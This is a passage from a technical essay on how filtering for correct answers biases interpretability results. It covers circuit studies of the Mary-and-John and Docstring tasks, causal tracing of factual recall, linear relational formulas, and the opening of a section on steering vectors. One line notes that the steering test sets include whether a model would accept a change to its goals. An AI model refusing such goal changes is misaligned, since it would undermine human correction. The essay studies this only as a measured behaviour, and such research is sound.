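Only patients who would survive with or without the treatment have two scores to compare, and the treatment raises their score by 200 points. But they make up a third of the treated survivors. The rest are frailer patients who survive only with the treatment, and they bring the treated average down to 700. The untreated survivors average 750, because half score 700 and half score 800. The treatment appears to lower quality of life by 50 points because the two averages cover different groups of patients.

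Giving the dead a score of zero doesn't work either. If the four groups were the same size, the average effect would then be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0, and the treatment would look useless. Rubin objects that this mixes facts with a value judgement about how bad death is. Researchers who enter 0 for an undefined patching score make a similar mistake, because a score of 0 already means the component contributes nothing.

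### Principal stratification

Frangakis and Rubin proposed a better approach in 2002, called principal stratification. The analyst groups patients by the outcomes they would have under each treatment, as in the table, and compares treated with untreated patients within one group. The treatment can't move anyone between groups, so the comparison is between the same kind of people.

It is hard to tell which group a patient belongs to. A treated patient who survives might have survived anyway or might have needed the treatment, and we see only one of the two outcomes. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026) note in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* that identifying the patients who would survive either way requires strong assumptions. One common assumption is that the treatment never kills anyone. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*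 explains that everyone who survives untreated would then also have survived with treatment, but the treated survivors still include both patients who needed the treatment and patients who didn't. Measurements from before the treatment can also help. In Rubin's example, each group starts with a distinctive quality of life, which is enough to recover the whole table.

Interpretability researchers have a much easier job, because they can run the same prompt under both conditions. Suppose a team wants to know whether fine-tuning, a round of extra training, makes a model rely more on one component. It measures the fraction of the correct answer's lead that the component restores, which requires a correct answer. It then runs 100 prompts through the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it:

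| Group | Prompts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| Right only after | 40 | undefined | 30% |
| Right only before | 10 | 90% | undefined |
| Both wrong | 10 | undefined | undefined |

If the team filters for correctness on each model separately, the average score is 58% before fine-tuning and 45% after, so the component seems to matter less. But on the 40 prompts that both models get right, the score rises from 50% to 60%. A medical researcher would have to infer which patients belong in the equivalent group, but the team can identify these prompts from its logs.

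If the models choose their words with some randomness, one run isn't enough to tell which group a prompt belongs to, so the team needs either repeated runs or a setting that always picks the top-scoring word. The comparison covers only 40 of the 100 prompts, and fine-tuning may have affected the other 60 differently.

In interpretability, a result is often undefined only because of the score the researchers chose. Unlike a dead patient, who has no quality of life on any scale, a model that answers wrongly still has activations and logits. The team can switch to a measure that is defined for all 100 prompts, such as how far the patch moves the logit of the correct answer.

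### Collider bias

A filter can also create false patterns among perfectly measured results. A collider is a variable with two causes. When researchers select cases based on a collider, its causes become associated among the selected cases, even if they are unrelated in general.

Suppose a model sometimes reasons through a problem and sometimes has a shortcut available, such as a telltale word in the question. Each is present on half of the prompts, independently of the other, and either is enough for a correct answer. With 400 prompts, the four combinations are equally common:

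| | Prompts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and shortcut | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning only | 100 | 100 |
| Shortcut only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |

Across all 400 prompts, reasoning is present in half of those with a shortcut and half of those without. A correctness filter removes the 100 prompts with neither. Reasoning is then present in 100 of the 200 remaining prompts with a shortcut, but in all 100 without one, because nothing else could have produced the right answer.

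A team that saw only the correct answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model first checks for a shortcut and reasons only when it doesn't find one.

Real models sometimes fail when they have reasoning or a shortcut and sometimes succeed when they have neither, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it has reasoning, a shortcut or both, and guesses correctly 25% of the time when it has neither. Reasoning is then present in 50% of the correct answers with the shortcut and 78% of those without it.

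Randomised trials have the same weakness. In Gonçalves and colleagues' example, both the treatment and being under 60 can help patients survive. Randomisation gives the treated and untreated groups a similar mix of ages at the start. Among the survivors, the mix probably differs between the groups, because more of the untreated survivors needed the advantage of being young to survive.

Recording the shortcut doesn't solve the problem. Reasoning is present in 200 of the 300 correct answers, or 67%, when the true share is 50%. The team might notice that prompts with the shortcut are overrepresented after filtering and reweight the two groups to their original equal sizes, as it could for short and long prompts. Its estimate would then be the average of 50% and 100%, which is 75%, even further from the truth. Reweighting worked for prompt length because, among prompts of the same length, the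 tool's failures were unrelated to the mechanism. Here, a prompt without the shortcut passes the filter if and only if the model reasoned.

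## Circuits tested on model successes and on model errors

Zhang and colleagues scored circuits separately on prompts the model answered correctly and prompts it got wrong. Across eight combinations of model and task, most circuits reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. The manual circuit for the Mary-and-John task matched over 99% of the correct answers and about 15% of the errors.

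### The circuit for the Mary-and-John task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) published that circuit for GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the answer is the person who receives the object. A person could solve it by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out any name that appears twice, and saying the remaining one.

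The circuit's attention heads carry out roughly those steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that John has already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads use this to steer the Name Mover Heads away from John, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and backup heads, which take over if researchers disable the main Name Movers.

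Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean ablation, replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on similar prompts with three unrelated names. In the intact model, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that difference, which gives it a faithfulness of 87%.

GPT-2 Small preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The right name's average lead over the wrong one is therefore almost entirely an average over successes, even though nobody removed the failures. Wang and colleagues produced more errors by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which mentions the recipient a second time. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. They left the circuit's behaviour on those prompts to future work.

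The error rate also depends on how researchers score the answer. The 99.3% comes from comparing the scores of only the two names. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 Small generate text freely and counted an answer as correct only if the first word was the right name. The model was correct on 79.7% of 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. A correctness filter would therefore drop about 1% of prompts under the first scoring rule and 20% under the second, which would remove nearly every prompt about keys.

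### Averages and single prompts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that this circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They calculated faithfulness for each prompt by dividing the circuit's lead for the right name by the full model's lead. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues encouraged researchers to check the worst case as well as the average.

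The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads and then divided. Miller and colleagues divided first and then averaged the percentages, which gave a substantially higher score.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are largely harmless. They identified a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit several prompts, and the scores still varied enormously. The worst scores came from prompts where switching from the corrupted input to the clean one barely changed the full model's output. The small-denominator problem is again a convincing explanation of scores like 10,000%, because the raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

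Prompts still matter when the denominator of Miller and colleagues' fraction is close to zero. The denominator is the model's lead for the right name, so it is close to zero when the model is close to choosing the wrong one. Suppose the model prefers John by 0.2 and the circuit prefers Mary by 0.2. The raw difference is only 0.4, which looks negligible beside an average lead of 3.56, but the circuit has given the opposite answer.

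uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, avoided division altogether. They compared the circuit's probabilities for the next word with the model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They used resample ablation, in which the replacement activity comes from one other prompt instead of an average. Over a million pairs of prompts that shared the same place and object, the average divergence was 0.59, and 99% of pairs were at or below 2.49. The worst pair reached 8.83.

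In all ten of the worst cases, the model named the right person and the circuit repeated the giver's name. For example, when a prompt about Stephen and Jacob ended with "Jacob gave a necklace to", the circuit answered Jacob. Seven of the ten cases involved a kiss or a necklace, though the dataset had eight objects. The circuit for the greater-than task did far better. Its worst divergence was 0.60, and its top answers in the ten worst cases were all permissible.

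A correctness filter would have kept all ten of those failures, because the model answered correctly. They were hidden by averaging alone.

### Separate scores for correct answers and errors

Zhang and colleagues calculate their agreement measure separately for the two kinds of prompt:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{model right}) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

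They call a match on the model's correct answers "correct agreement" and a match on its errors "error agreement". The circuit matches an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model, so a right answer counts as a disagreement.

They generated 100,000 test prompts for the Mary-and-John task, and GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884. They ran each circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the correct prompts, weighting the results to represent the full set. Besides the manual circuit, they tested circuits from three automated methods. ACDC deletes connections whose removal barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns by training which connections to keep. Under mean ablation, the results were:

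| Circuit | Average faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favors the right name by the same average margin as the model. The manual circuit scores 0.956 but reproduces fewer than one in six of the model's errors.

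A coin flip would match half of the full model's errors, since there are only two names to choose from. The manual circuit matches only 15% of them and gives the right name on the other 85%. Overall, the circuit, which is meant to explain how GPT-2 Small does the task, gets about 99.4% of the prompts right, against 99.1% for the full model.

An overall agreement score would not show this. The manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, and a circuit that reproduced every correct answer but none of the errors would score 99.1%. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports 99.00% overall agreement for the published circuit on 100 test prompts. At its usual error rate, GPT-2 Small would get about one of 100 prompts wrong.

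The follow-up also shows that a better faithfulness score doesn't guarantee better agreement. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized circuits from four automated methods, on four tasks. The circuit with the better KL-based faithfulness score reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Resample ablation narrows the gap on the Mary-and-John task. The manual circuit's agreement with the model rises to 40.6% on the model's errors but falls to 91.2% on its correct answers. Random disturbance would push both figures toward 50%, so some of the apparent improvement on errors could be noise.

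### Tasks where the model fails more often

The Docstring task has many more errors. A four-layer model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and researchers score its choice among 14 candidates. The model was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. Resample ablation cut the gap from 41 points to 8, but mostly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%.

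The EAP-IG circuit for Docstring is the clearest exception to the pattern. It matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation, and 66.3% of both under resample ablation. Random guessing among the 14 candidates would match about 7% of errors, so this circuit reproduces many of the model's mistakes. Even this result depends on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity outside the circuit with constants trained to make the circuit behave like the model, agreement rose to about 90% on correct answers and fell to 60% on errors.

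The other six settings come from the *MIB* benchmark. Five use multiple-choice science questions, from an easy set and a harder one called ARC-Challenge. The sixth uses subtraction. On ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma-2 2B matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its errors. The gap persisted for most circuit sizes.

MIB already has a score that should be sensitive to this. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, combined over a range of circuit sizes, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used MIB, suggests using this score to explain everything the model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour. Gemma's circuits on ARC-Challenge scored 0.055, close to perfect. However, the score is still calculated from average task performance. It also weights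 each range of sizes by its width, so half of it comes from circuits that contain at least half of the model's connections, and less than 1% comes from circuits as small as the one that missed 46% of the errors.

Some tasks can't be included in this test because the models make too few errors on them. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because an earlier study had reported that GPT-2 Small's top answer was always correct. They also left out two MIB tasks because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other. The greater-than circuit's good worst-case results therefore come from a task on which the model makes essentially no mistakes.

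### What a correctness filter would change

None of these gaps came from a correctness filter. The data for finding the automated circuits included the model's errors, which made up 135 of 13,000 prompts on the Mary-and-John task and between 4.9% and 41.1% of the examples in the MIB settings. On the Mary-and-John and Docstring tasks, the target for the automated methods was also the model's own probabilities, whether or not the model was right. The study by Zhang and colleagues shows that an average dominated by successes can hide such gaps. It doesn't show how much damage a filter does when researchers use one to find a circuit, because they did not compare circuits found with and without the errors.

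The selection gap from filtering at the testing stage can be calculated from the error rate and the circuit's agreement scores on successes and on errors. For the manual Docstring circuit under mean ablation, agreement on all prompts is about 62.5%. A team that tested the circuit only on correct answers would report 77.1%, a selection gap of nearly 15 points. For the manual circuit on the Mary-and-John task, the same filter would raise agreement only from 98.8% to 99.5%, a gap of 0.7 points, even though agreement is 84 points lower on errors than on successes. The gap is small because there are too few errors to have much effect on the average.

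Some circuit studies exclude cases where the model fails before they begin the analysis. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt of the Mary-and-John task, but only where the model names the right person. The circuits cluster by prompt format. The results don't show whether circuits for the model's errors would join those clusters or form new ones.

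### Rare errors and close calls

The gaps on the Mary-and-John task may exist because errors make up only 1% of the discovery data, too few for discovery methods to learn from. A shortage of errors doesn't explain the result for Gemma on ARC-Challenge, where they make up 430 of 1,119 examples (38.4%).

Zhang and colleagues also reran ACDC on the Mary-and-John task with half of the total weight on errors. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Using 500 different errors and 500 correct prompts raised error agreement to 44.2%, with a similar drop in correct agreement. The rarity of errors therefore explains part of the low error agreement, but compensating for it this way lowers overall agreement. At the model's usual error rate, the reweighted circuit would match about 25 more errors and about 760 fewer correct answers in every 10,000 prompts.

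Another possibility is that errors are close calls. If the model barely prefers one answer to another, any small difference between the circuit and the model can flip the choice, whether or not the model was right. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer on which the model's top two candidates were about equally far apart, to within 0.1 logits. They then compared agreement within the matched pairs:

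| Circuit and setting | Gap before matching | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John, manual, mean ablation | 84 points | 80 points |
| Mary-and-John, EAP-IG, mean ablation | 57 points | 40 points |
| Mary-and-John, EAP-IG, resample ablation | 46 points | 22 points |
| Docstring, manual, mean ablation | 41 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, 2% of connections | 25 points | −8 points |

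For Llama, close calls account for the whole gap. The circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, which is lower than the 54.9% it matched on errors. Close calls also explain between a third and a half of the gap for the EAP-IG circuit on the Mary-and-John task. They explain very little of the gap for either manual circuit, and all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation on that task still had a gap after matching. Some MIB gaps also remained, including gaps of 15 to 21 points for Gemma on the easier science questions at three circuit sizes.

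Matching successes and errors on closeness can't rule out a constant bias. Suppose a circuit behaves exactly like the model except that it always adds one logit to the right name. It would reproduce every correct answer but none of the errors the model made by less than one logit, and this gap would remain after matching. The circuit wouldn't be missing any mechanism specific to errors, and researchers could fix it by subtracting the logit. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of correction when they tried to repair the manual circuit.

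### Repairing the circuit

The repair adds attention heads back to the manual circuit at particular positions in the prompt, such as the recipient's name or the last word. A search algorithm used gradients to pick promising candidates from 3,574 possible additions, then tested them directly. It rewarded additions that reproduced more errors, with penalties for circuit size and for losing more than half a percentage point of correct agreement.

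The final version added 63 heads at specific positions to the original 26. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 26,000 prompts that the search had not used, including 225 model errors:

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original manual circuit | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| With a constant bias toward the giver's name | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| With random additions of matched structure | not reported | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) |
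| With the 63 selected additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

The constant bias barely helped, so the original circuit's problem is not just that it leans too far toward the right name. The random additions show that about a quarter of the improvement comes from having a bigger circuit, and the rest depends on which heads the search chose. The selected additions also helped under resample ablation, where agreement rose from 41% to 61% on the model's errors and from 91% to 98% on its correct answers.

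The repair makes the circuit more than three times its original size, and so harder to understand. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement also fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point drop the search was supposed to allow.

The repaired circuit matches 137 more of the model's errors than the original does, but 106 fewer of its correct answers. The net gain is 31 prompts out of 26,000, which raises overall agreement by about 0.1 percentage points. Researchers who looked only at overall agreement would have had little reason to investigate further.

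### How the missing heads produce the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the restored heads cause the 137 newly reproduced errors. One example is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 Small completes with Courtney. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies more from positions where the two match better.

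In the main route, the restored heads add information about the object, here the bone. This changes the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, which would normally steer the Name Movers away from Courtney. The Name Movers' queries change as a result, so these heads attend more to Courtney and copy that name. To check this, the researchers patched only the changed S-Inhibition signal into the original 26-head circuit. The circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

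They also replaced the information from the object with information from a version of the prompt in which the object was a snack. With this change, the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this while holding the S-Inhibition signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. This means that much of the object's influence goes through that signal.

The second route starts in the model's first layer, where five restored heads change how the model represents the recipient's name, and so change the attention key at that position. The ordinary Name Movers then attend less to the recipient's name, and the Negative Name Movers, which make the model less likely to output it, attend to it more. Patching in the changed keys at the recipient's name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and patching them in anywhere else reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up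 to 155, which is 18 more than 137, either change is enough by itself on at least 18 prompts.

These results suggest that a circuit study needs to explain errors as well as successes. In the main route to error, the Name Mover heads, which copy the right name on most prompts, copy the wrong one because they receive a different signal. An account of when these heads succeed therefore needs to include that signal.

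They also show that the three-step description of the task is incomplete, because it gives the object no role. The kisses and necklaces in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's worst cases, and the keys in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's failures, also suggest that the object matters. Nobody has worked out which property of these words is responsible. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found an internal feature, labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, that was strongly active on the prompts about keys. When they removed it, accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

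Zhang and colleagues traced only the 137 of 225 test-set errors on which the repair worked. They left out 32 that the original circuit already reproduced and 56 that the repaired circuit still missed. The two routes therefore describe 61% of the errors, and the rest may arise differently.

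## Studies of factual knowledge restricted to facts the model gets right

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They concluded that the model retrieves them in its middle layers. They based this on an average over 1,000 prompts, all of which the model had completed correctly.

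### Causal tracing on known facts

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise, as in the example about Virginia State Route 33. The researchers add the noise to the activations for the subject's name, then restore the original activity at one position in the prompt and one part of the network. The effect of that part is

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noise}}$$

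where *P* is the probability the model gives to the correct next word.

Meng and colleagues chose prompts by taking facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built, and letting GPT-2 XL continue the text, always picking the most likely next word. They counted a fact as "known by GPT-2 XL" if the continuation named the correct answer before any other capitalised word. The prompt was all the text before the answer, including any words the model had added. For example, if the model continued "The Space Needle is" with "located in downtown Seattle", the prompt would become "The Space Needle is located in downtown". They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

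Calling these facts "known" is generous, because the correct word ranked first but had an average probability of only 27.0%. A low probability doesn't prove that a prediction is a guess, since the probability may be split between two ways to phrase the same fact. But one of the published traces does look like a guess. No part of the subject's name was decisive, and the prediction that the person played the piano seems to have come from the word "performing".

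Noise reduced the average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues then restored the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process each position separately. Restoring ten consecutive modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the average probability by up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward modules recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

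This conclusion covers only CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The experiment doesn't show what the middle layers do when the model names the wrong city for a landmark. The researchers could have tested this by tracing the probability of the word the model predicts, whether or not it is correct.

The filter was even stricter for larger models. Meng and colleagues reused the GPT-2 XL prompts for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion parameters, and dropped any prompt for which the larger model gave a different answer. This excluded facts that only the larger models got right. The traces looked similar across the three models, but the comparison covered only facts that GPT-2 XL, the smallest, got right.

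### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A correct answer doesn't show that the model recalled the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) apply this objection to causal tracing. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have recalled where she was born, or it may have inferred the answer from her Swedish-sounding name. They counted 1,209 known CounterFact prompts and judged that the model probably relied on such a heuristic for 510 of them (42%). In another check, they found 365 (30%) whose subjects were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised.

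They then built separate sets of prompts for four scenarios:

| Scenario | Prompts chosen | Number for GPT-2 XL | Where restoring activity mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct, confident answers about popular subjects, with no heuristic detected | 1,322 | Middle layers, last token of the subject |
| Heuristics | Confident answers about invented subjects, with one heuristic detected | 8,352 | No particular place |
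| Guesswork | Unconfident answers about obscure subjects | 3,282 | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact | 1,000 | Late layers, last token of the prompt |

The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. Popular subjects had at least 1,000 Wikipedia page views in 2019. To detect heuristics, the researchers checked whether the answer overlapped with the subject's name, whether the model already associated the name with the place it gave as the answer, and whether it gave the same answer when they replaced the subject with a word like "He" or "It". For Serok Nuvrome, one of the invented subjects, GPT-2 XL gives Ukraine as the country of citizenship.

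Of the four scenarios, only exact recall shows the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported. The scenarios differ in individual prompts as well as in averages. A small classifier given only a prompt's tracing results identified the right scenario 72–78% of the time, depending on the model.

In the most useful experiment, Saynova and colleagues mixed the scenarios back together and traced 1,000 prompts, about a third each from exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. The average effect again peaked in the middle layers, although 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that don't show this peak on their own.

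Suppose restoring the middle layers recovers 45% of the lost probability on exact-recall prompts and 6% on the others. If about a third of the prompts are exact-recall, the average is about 19%, which is still a peak as long as every other part of the network averages less. A mechanism that contributes equally to every answer could produce the same average.

Saynova and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the original sample was such a mixture. Their results strengthen the claim that GPT-2 XL recalls memorised facts in its middle layers, because the peak is clearest on the facts that the model has most likely memorised. But the broader claim that GPT-2 XL completes factual prompts this way looks wrong for many prompts, including some that the model completes correctly.

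A second method gave a similar result. When the researchers blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name, the probability of the answer fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. In an earlier study of correct predictions, Geva and colleagues (2023) reported a 60% fall, which is what an even mixture of recall and guesswork would produce.

These scenarios don't isolate the effect of being wrong. The guesswork set contains errors, such as placing the origin of the Berlin record label Sonar Kollektiv in Russia, but the results combine wrong guesses with correct ones. Exact recall differs from guesswork in correctness, confidence and popularity. The exact recall set can also include prompts where the correct answer came second or third, which an ordinary correctness filter would drop. Saynova and colleagues add that their results within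 each set change with the probability of the answer, so confidence may explain part of the difference between sets.

Meng and colleagues further supported their hypothesis by changing facts through edits to a single middle-layer module. After one such edit, the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. Saynova and colleagues interpret this to mean that tracing and editing may measure different things, and that tracing could still be right about where the model stores its facts. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence about how the model normally recalls a fact, and even weaker evidence about how it processes prompts it gets wrong.

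### One formula for each relation

Another line of research asks how the model gets from a subject to a fact about it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often stand in for most of the network. It is called a linear relational embedding:

$$\hat{o} = \beta W s + b$$

For the relation "plays the instrument", *s* is the model's middle-layer activity for a musician such as Miles Davis, and *ô* is an estimate of the model's final activity, from which the model picks the next word. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every musician, and β is a scaling factor. The researchers estimate *W* and *b* from eight examples by measuring how the final activity responds to small changes in *s*.

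They then try the formula on new subjects and measure its faithfulness, the share of subjects for which it gives the same next word as the full model. For GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% on almost half of the 47 relations they tested. No linear method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on company CEOs, though GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly.

Hernandez and colleagues scored the formulas only on facts that the model got right. For GPT-J, that was 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples, or 48%. If a relation kept 48% of its facts and had a faithfulness of 60% on those, its faithfulness on all facts could be anywhere from 29% to 81%.

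The definition of faithfulness doesn't require this filter. The score compares the formula with the model's own answer, so it is still well defined when that answer is wrong, and researchers could calculate it for the errors they discard.

### Fitting the formula to wrong answers

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) attribute the filter to an assumption that the formula exists only once the model has learned the facts. They tested part of this assumption on OLMo-7B, an open language model, by fitting formulas to sets of eight examples of which the model got all, half or none right. On average, the choice of set made no notable difference to faithfulness or to causality, which measures how often an edit based on the formula changes the model's answer to a chosen alternative.

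Filtering the fitting examples for correctness appears not to help. Merullo and colleagues compared versions of a model from different stages of its training, which get different facts right. Dropping the filter also let them fit every version to the same eight examples.

Errors work as well, plausibly because the equations for *W* and *b* use only the model's own activity, not the correct answer for the example. A wrong answer is also usually the right kind of thing. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity Is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, collected 13,960 answers from four models that didn't match the reference answer, and judged 81% of them plausible values for the relation. A model that names the wrong country has still responded to a question about countries, and the formula may need little more than that from its eight examples.

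The comparison also has a selection problem, because Merullo and colleagues had to leave out relations on which OLMo-7B made too few errors to fit a formula. The finding may therefore not extend to the relations the model answers most accurately.

The result from Merullo and colleagues is also weak evidence about the effect of filtering the scoring examples, because they changed which examples produced the formula. Suppose a relation has 100 test subjects, the model is right about 50 of them, and the formula matches 40 of those 50 answers. If the formula also matches 40 of the 50 wrong answers, its faithfulness is 80% with or without the filter. If it matches only 5 of them, its faithfulness is 80% with the filter and 45% without it. Measuring this selection gap would require holding the formula fixed and comparing its scores on right and wrong answers.

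### Scoring the formula on wrong answers

Lu and colleagues come closer to such a test by asking four models about 3,000 invented subjects across 15 relations, for example which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to. The right response is to admit ignorance, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination. The models hallucinated more on relations that a linear formula fits better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

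The main analysis, which aims to explain hallucinations, measures linearity on real facts whether or not the model knows them. A score based only on correct answers would be an odd choice for that purpose. A secondary check still measures faithfulness only on facts where the model gets the first token right, which are 48% of facts for Gemma and 79% for Llama, with Mistral and Qwen in between. Every relation kept at least three test examples, which is a very low minimum for estimating a percentage.

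Faithfulness measured only on facts the model gets right also correlates with hallucination, at 0.53 to 0.83, so the conclusion holds under either measure. But the two measures differ in more than the filter. For the main one, the researchers write the true answer into the text and test how closely a formula predicts the model's activity for it, even if the model would have answered differently. The similar correlations support the hallucination result, but they don't measure how much the filter changes faithfulness.

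Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, score formulas against the model's own top answer for every subject, whether or not that answer is correct. On OLMo-3-7B, a later model in the same family, faithfulness ranges from 5% for company CEOs to 100% for the languages of countries. They don't report separate scores for correct answers, so the selection gap is unknown here too, although the data needed to calculate it should already exist.

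Removing the filter doesn't make faithfulness a good measure by itself. When asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A formula that output "University" for everyone would score 59%, the same as the fitted formula. A correctness filter wouldn't fix this, because the standard test checks only the first token and 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset start with "University".

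Rohweder and colleagues did use a correctness filter in another experiment, and they report exactly what it removed. To find which part of the formula encodes the relation, they replaced the subject term, β*Ws*, in the formula for capitals with the subject term from the formula for largest cities. The altered formula still produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original, which suggests that the constant *b* encodes much of the relation.

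The experiment used 22 of 31 candidate countries, those for which the model correctly named both the capital and the largest city. For each of the nine rejected countries, the model had given the same city for both. Dropping them was reasonable because a swap can't show which relation determined the output when both have the same answer. But the experiment was about how the model tells relations apart, and the filter removed every country where it failed to do so. The result therefore applies only where the model already distinguishes the two relations.

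### Two kinds of wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, or because something else overrides a fact it has. Hernandez and colleagues studied the second case by giving GPT-J misleading prompts. For example, a prompt would state twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then have the model complete the same sentence. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the correct answer first only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's formula to the model's activity for the subject (England in this example), the correct answer came first 54% of the time and was in the top three 71% of the time.

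In many of these errors, the right fact was still available in the model's activity for the subject. A correctness filter would have dropped almost all of them. However, the experiment used only facts that GPT-J gets right without the bait, so it can't show what happens when the model has no fact to recall.

The invented subjects and the guesswork prompts are better evidence about missing knowledge. In the guesswork traces, the late layers matter most. Saynova and colleagues suggest that these layers use general information about the relation and the subject to raise the probability of a suitable answer. Lu and colleagues found correlations that fit the idea that a model can apply a relation's formula to a name it has never seen, but they didn't test this inside the model.

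Some errors may fit neither description. Rohweder and colleagues read out what OLMo-3-7B associates with Rolf Thommessen, listed in the dataset as an actor, and the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word. They suspect the model confused him with a law firm called Thommessen, known for its digital whistleblowing service. If so, the model's recall may have worked correctly but retrieved information about the firm instead of the actor.

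## Interventions, probes and explanation tools that work on only some inputs

Interpretability methods often fail on inputs that the model handles correctly. A correctness filter keeps those inputs, so researchers have to decide separately whether to count them.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering backfires in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They used 36 sets of two-option questions, each covering one behaviour, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals. To build a steering vector, they ran the model on each training question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other, and averaged the differences in activations at one layer.

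Next, they added the vector while the model answered new questions. For each question they recorded

$$\Delta = \text{lead}_{\text{steered}} - \text{lead}_{\text{unsteered}}$$

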